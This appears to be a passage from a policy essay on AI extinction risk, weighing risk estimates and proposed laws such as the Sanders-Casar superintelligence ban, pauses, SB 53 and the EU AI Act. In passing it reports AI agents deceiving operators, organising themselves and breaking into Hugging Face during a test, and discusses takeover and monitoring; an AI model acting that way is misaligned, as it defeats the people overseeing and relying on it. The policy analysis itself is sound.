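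Uncertainty about the risk is a weaker objection than it looks. Someone who cannot choose between 0.38 and 3 percent should act on roughly the average, 1.7 percent, rather than on zero. A cheap measure is worth its cost at either figure. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* proposes to spend "a few million" dollars on ways to monitor AI systems for traits such as ambition and self-replication. At $5 million, this would cost each American about 1.5 cents and would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 1.5 in a billion.

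Delay can also kill people, if AI would have cured them. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million deaths. A one-year pause would then have to lower the chance of everyone's death by about 0.07 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the pause would have to remove less than a hundredth of the danger, but for someone who puts it at 0.38 percent, it would have to remove nearly a fifth, which is much harder. Jones found in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), that people should accept much more existential risk for longer lives than for faster growth, because extra money matters less and less to people who are already rich. But delay might cause fewer deaths than this estimate suggests, because researchers could go on using existing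 models to look for drugs, and a new drug spends years in trials however it was discovered.

Critics also say that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, because a large enough disaster outweighs any cost, however unlikely the disaster is. Jones's version doesn't have that problem. In it, avoiding a one in a billion chance of death is worth one cent to each person, or $3.4 million across the United States, which is too little to fund a sizeable government department. The problem arises when people count everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom has suggested that the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives, and a one in a billion chance of losing those amounts to ten million expected deaths. With numbers that large, any story about extinction seems to justify action, including one in which a ban on AI leaves humanity unable to stop a plague.

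The method also fails for large risks, because it values a 10 percent chance of death at $1 million a person, which most Americans don't have. It works best for risks from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, which is where many forecasters put the danger. In that range, it supports spending far more on safety than anyone now spends. But it doesn't support a particular law without an estimate of what that law would achieve.

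### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers one able to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published three weeks before the bill, had a wider first definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That wording might have covered a product already on sale, because on the day they announced the plan, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to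 count as artificial general intelligence.

The change from matching people to beating them also excludes some machines that would make people redundant. A machine that did every job exactly as well as a person, at a tenth of the cost, would leave everyone without work but fall outside the first definition. The bill is not intended to save jobs and would not save them.

The second definition is hard to apply, because no safe test can show that a system is able to destroy humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such characteristics in the bill. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban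 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, inside a company or outside it.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues persuasively that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors stated in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Almost any language model can also deceive people, if bluffing at poker or writing a scam letter counts. A narrower bill would have covered only systems that deceive their operators without being told to, which is what worried people about OpenAI's agents. Casar told reporters that the bill would not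 pause all AI systems, and expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs, but a court would have to work from the text. Because the bill uses the word "possess", it could also apply to a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a temporary pause would accompany the ban. It would cover advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Independent estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

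A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability to a third every year, a system that needed 10^25 operations would need about a ninth of that two years later, and would escape the rule. The list of precursor characteristics covers that gap, but it is vague, as Reason complains.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer who trained a model despite suspecting that it would be able to automate research might be committing a crime. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone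 building a bomb, however, AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

In their summary, Sanders and Casar also tasked the new agency with supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If the warning is right about loss of control, the agency could do that only very early, before the superintelligence had copied itself elsewhere.

The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and its sponsors also want to use export controls and coordinate with allies. But the bill can't oblige China to agree. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous research also faced the difficulty of checking what other countries do. Verification may be easier for AI than it was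 for germ weapons, because the largest models need enormous data centres with specialised chips, but it will become harder if smaller models become capable enough to be dangerous.

The ban in Sanders's bill would be permanent, whereas in 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition that could be lifted once there was scientific agreement and public support. Fear of machines with their own aims supports a prohibition that lasts until somebody works out how to control them. A permanent ban needs another reason, such as the belief that nobody should own a superintelligence even if it obeys. Sanders appears to believe this, but he argued for the bill mostly on the grounds of control.

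Researchers at leading laboratories, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety group, endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested that the next Congress consider a "skinny bill" dealing only with AI that repeatedly builds better AI.

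### Pause to do what?

Bernie Sanders supported his call for a pause by quoting Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, on how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. He asked what the pause would be used for and wrote, "You should have a clear story for why you're pausing" (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026).

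Patel would still support a pause just before AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, so that people could make sure those systems were well monitored, "robustly aligned", and able to align their successors. A government can probably use a pause only once or twice before companies and rival countries stop cooperating, so the timing matters. Researchers may also learn more about controlling dangerous systems by working on similar systems than by spending another year on weaker ones.

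He also pointed out that computing infrastructure would keep growing during a halt. Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every year and training stops for three years. When training resumed, a company could use eight times as much computing power as before, and abilities that would have arrived gradually might arrive all at once, giving people less warning than if nobody had paused.

The bill does contain an answer to Patel's question, which is to pause until a regulator exists. This is reasonable, since a government without trained staff can't judge whether a model is safe. But the length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could set up the regulator. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the November 2002 law that created it, mostly because it took over existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire scarce experts whom laboratories pay extremely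 well. A president who disliked the plan could leave posts empty, and the pause would then continue without anyone preparing to regulate AI.

Sanders had already proposed a more direct remedy for the accumulation of chips. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. If both bills passed, computing power would grow much more slowly in the United States during the pause, though it could still grow elsewhere. A regulator could also let companies resume in stages, for example by limiting each new model to twice the computing power of the last.

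Patel's plan requires people to recognise the right moment to pause and be ready to stop when it arrives, which may be soon. The evaluators at METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration. Congress can't write and pass a law in the few weeks before AI starts to improve itself very quickly, so a government that wants Patel's pause would need the legal power in advance. The law could name the trigger, such as an independent finding that AI had made research five times faster, and list the tests a company must pass before it resumes. Casar's narrower bill could become a law of that kind. Patel has a strong objection to an open-ended halt starting tomorrow, but it is much weaker against a law that allows a halt for a stated purpose.

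In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and a month later Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such offers commit these company leaders to little while nobody can meet the condition. But they suggest that companies might object less than expected to a rule that binds all of them, because it would remove the fear of stopping alone.

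### Who has to prove what

More modest measures differ mostly in what they require a company to show, and to whom. The weakest, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, don't require companies to show anything. That bill, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

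The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary but more demanding. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The pledges that Sanders quoted back to three chief executives in August were also voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether its systems have become too dangerous. According to Roll Call, Casar objected that relying on a firm's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

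California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises enforceable. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, including cases where a model evades its developer's control. But the law does not let California stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million.

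The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Sanders's bill would halt development at the same threshold, while the Act requires the model's maker to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion.

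A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Possible sources of that loss include deception, self-replication and power-seeking. European regulation therefore already treats machines with their own aims as something to test for. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, some lawyers argue that the act does not cover such testing because it exempts research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

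Compulsory government testing would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over internal material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Officials would not have to rely on a developer's description of what its model can do. But they would also hold copies of extremely valuable secrets that foreign spies would try to steal.

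In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Requiring proof protects companies from officials who act on a hunch. But if a system hides its intentions, it might be too late to block it by the time the danger is imminent and can be proved in court. Sanders's bill would instead require the company to win approval first, as a drug company does.

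Several of these measures would be worth having even if AI could never cause extinction.

| Measure | Part of the warning it addresses | Its value if the fear of extinction is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Redundancy | High if wages fall, otherwise a costly tax on one industry |
| Right to a human decision | Disempowerment | High, since machines already make mistakes about loans and benefits |
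| Incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Loss of control | High, since agents have already broken into companies |
| Government testing before release | Elimination, mainly through weapons | Moderate, since it would also catch tools for cyberattacks |
| Pause on the largest models | Elimination | Low, apart from time to repair software and train regulators |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Elimination and disempowerment | Very low, unless people fear the owners as well |

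The measures near the top of the table, apart from the fund, are fairly cheap or easy to reverse. They also require less agreement about the future. A senator who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and one who puts it at one in ten can both vote for incident reporting, or for the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, though for different reasons.

If the risk really is 10 percent within a decade, the modest measures are not enough, because a law that only produces reports would document the risk without reducing it. Reports and tests can still supply evidence that would justify a pause or show that none is needed. Without them, Congress would have to decide about a ban largely on the word of people who disagree with one another.

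### From "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump's changes of position in the autumn of 2026 show that a fear can change policy even when the person in charge doesn't share it. On 14 September, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Eight days later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", as Roll Call reported. A week after that he signed the accord with the AI companies, and on 4 October he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

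In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

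These statements are less contradictory than they seem. Trump may have accepted that AI helps hackers without accepting that it could kill everybody, and a voluntary guardrail isn't robust regulation. Throughout, he described AI as a race that the United States must win, which rules out any measure that slows American companies more than Chinese ones. Sanders, Steinhauser and Representative Ro Khanna all urged him to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, and such negotiated limits are the only kind of restriction that fits his reasoning.

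Politics probably mattered as much as evidence. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterms, though many of those voters were worried about electricity bills, not extinction. Politicians can respond to that anger by promising guardrails without deciding which fear they are addressing.

Trump has also made the debate harder to follow. He prefers to call all AI "superintelligence" because he says the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and he ordered federal agencies to use the new term. An American who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban chatbots.

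Two weeks after Trump rejected robust regulation, the White House announced the December deadline for auditors. Any of the six companies could miss the deadline without breaking a law.
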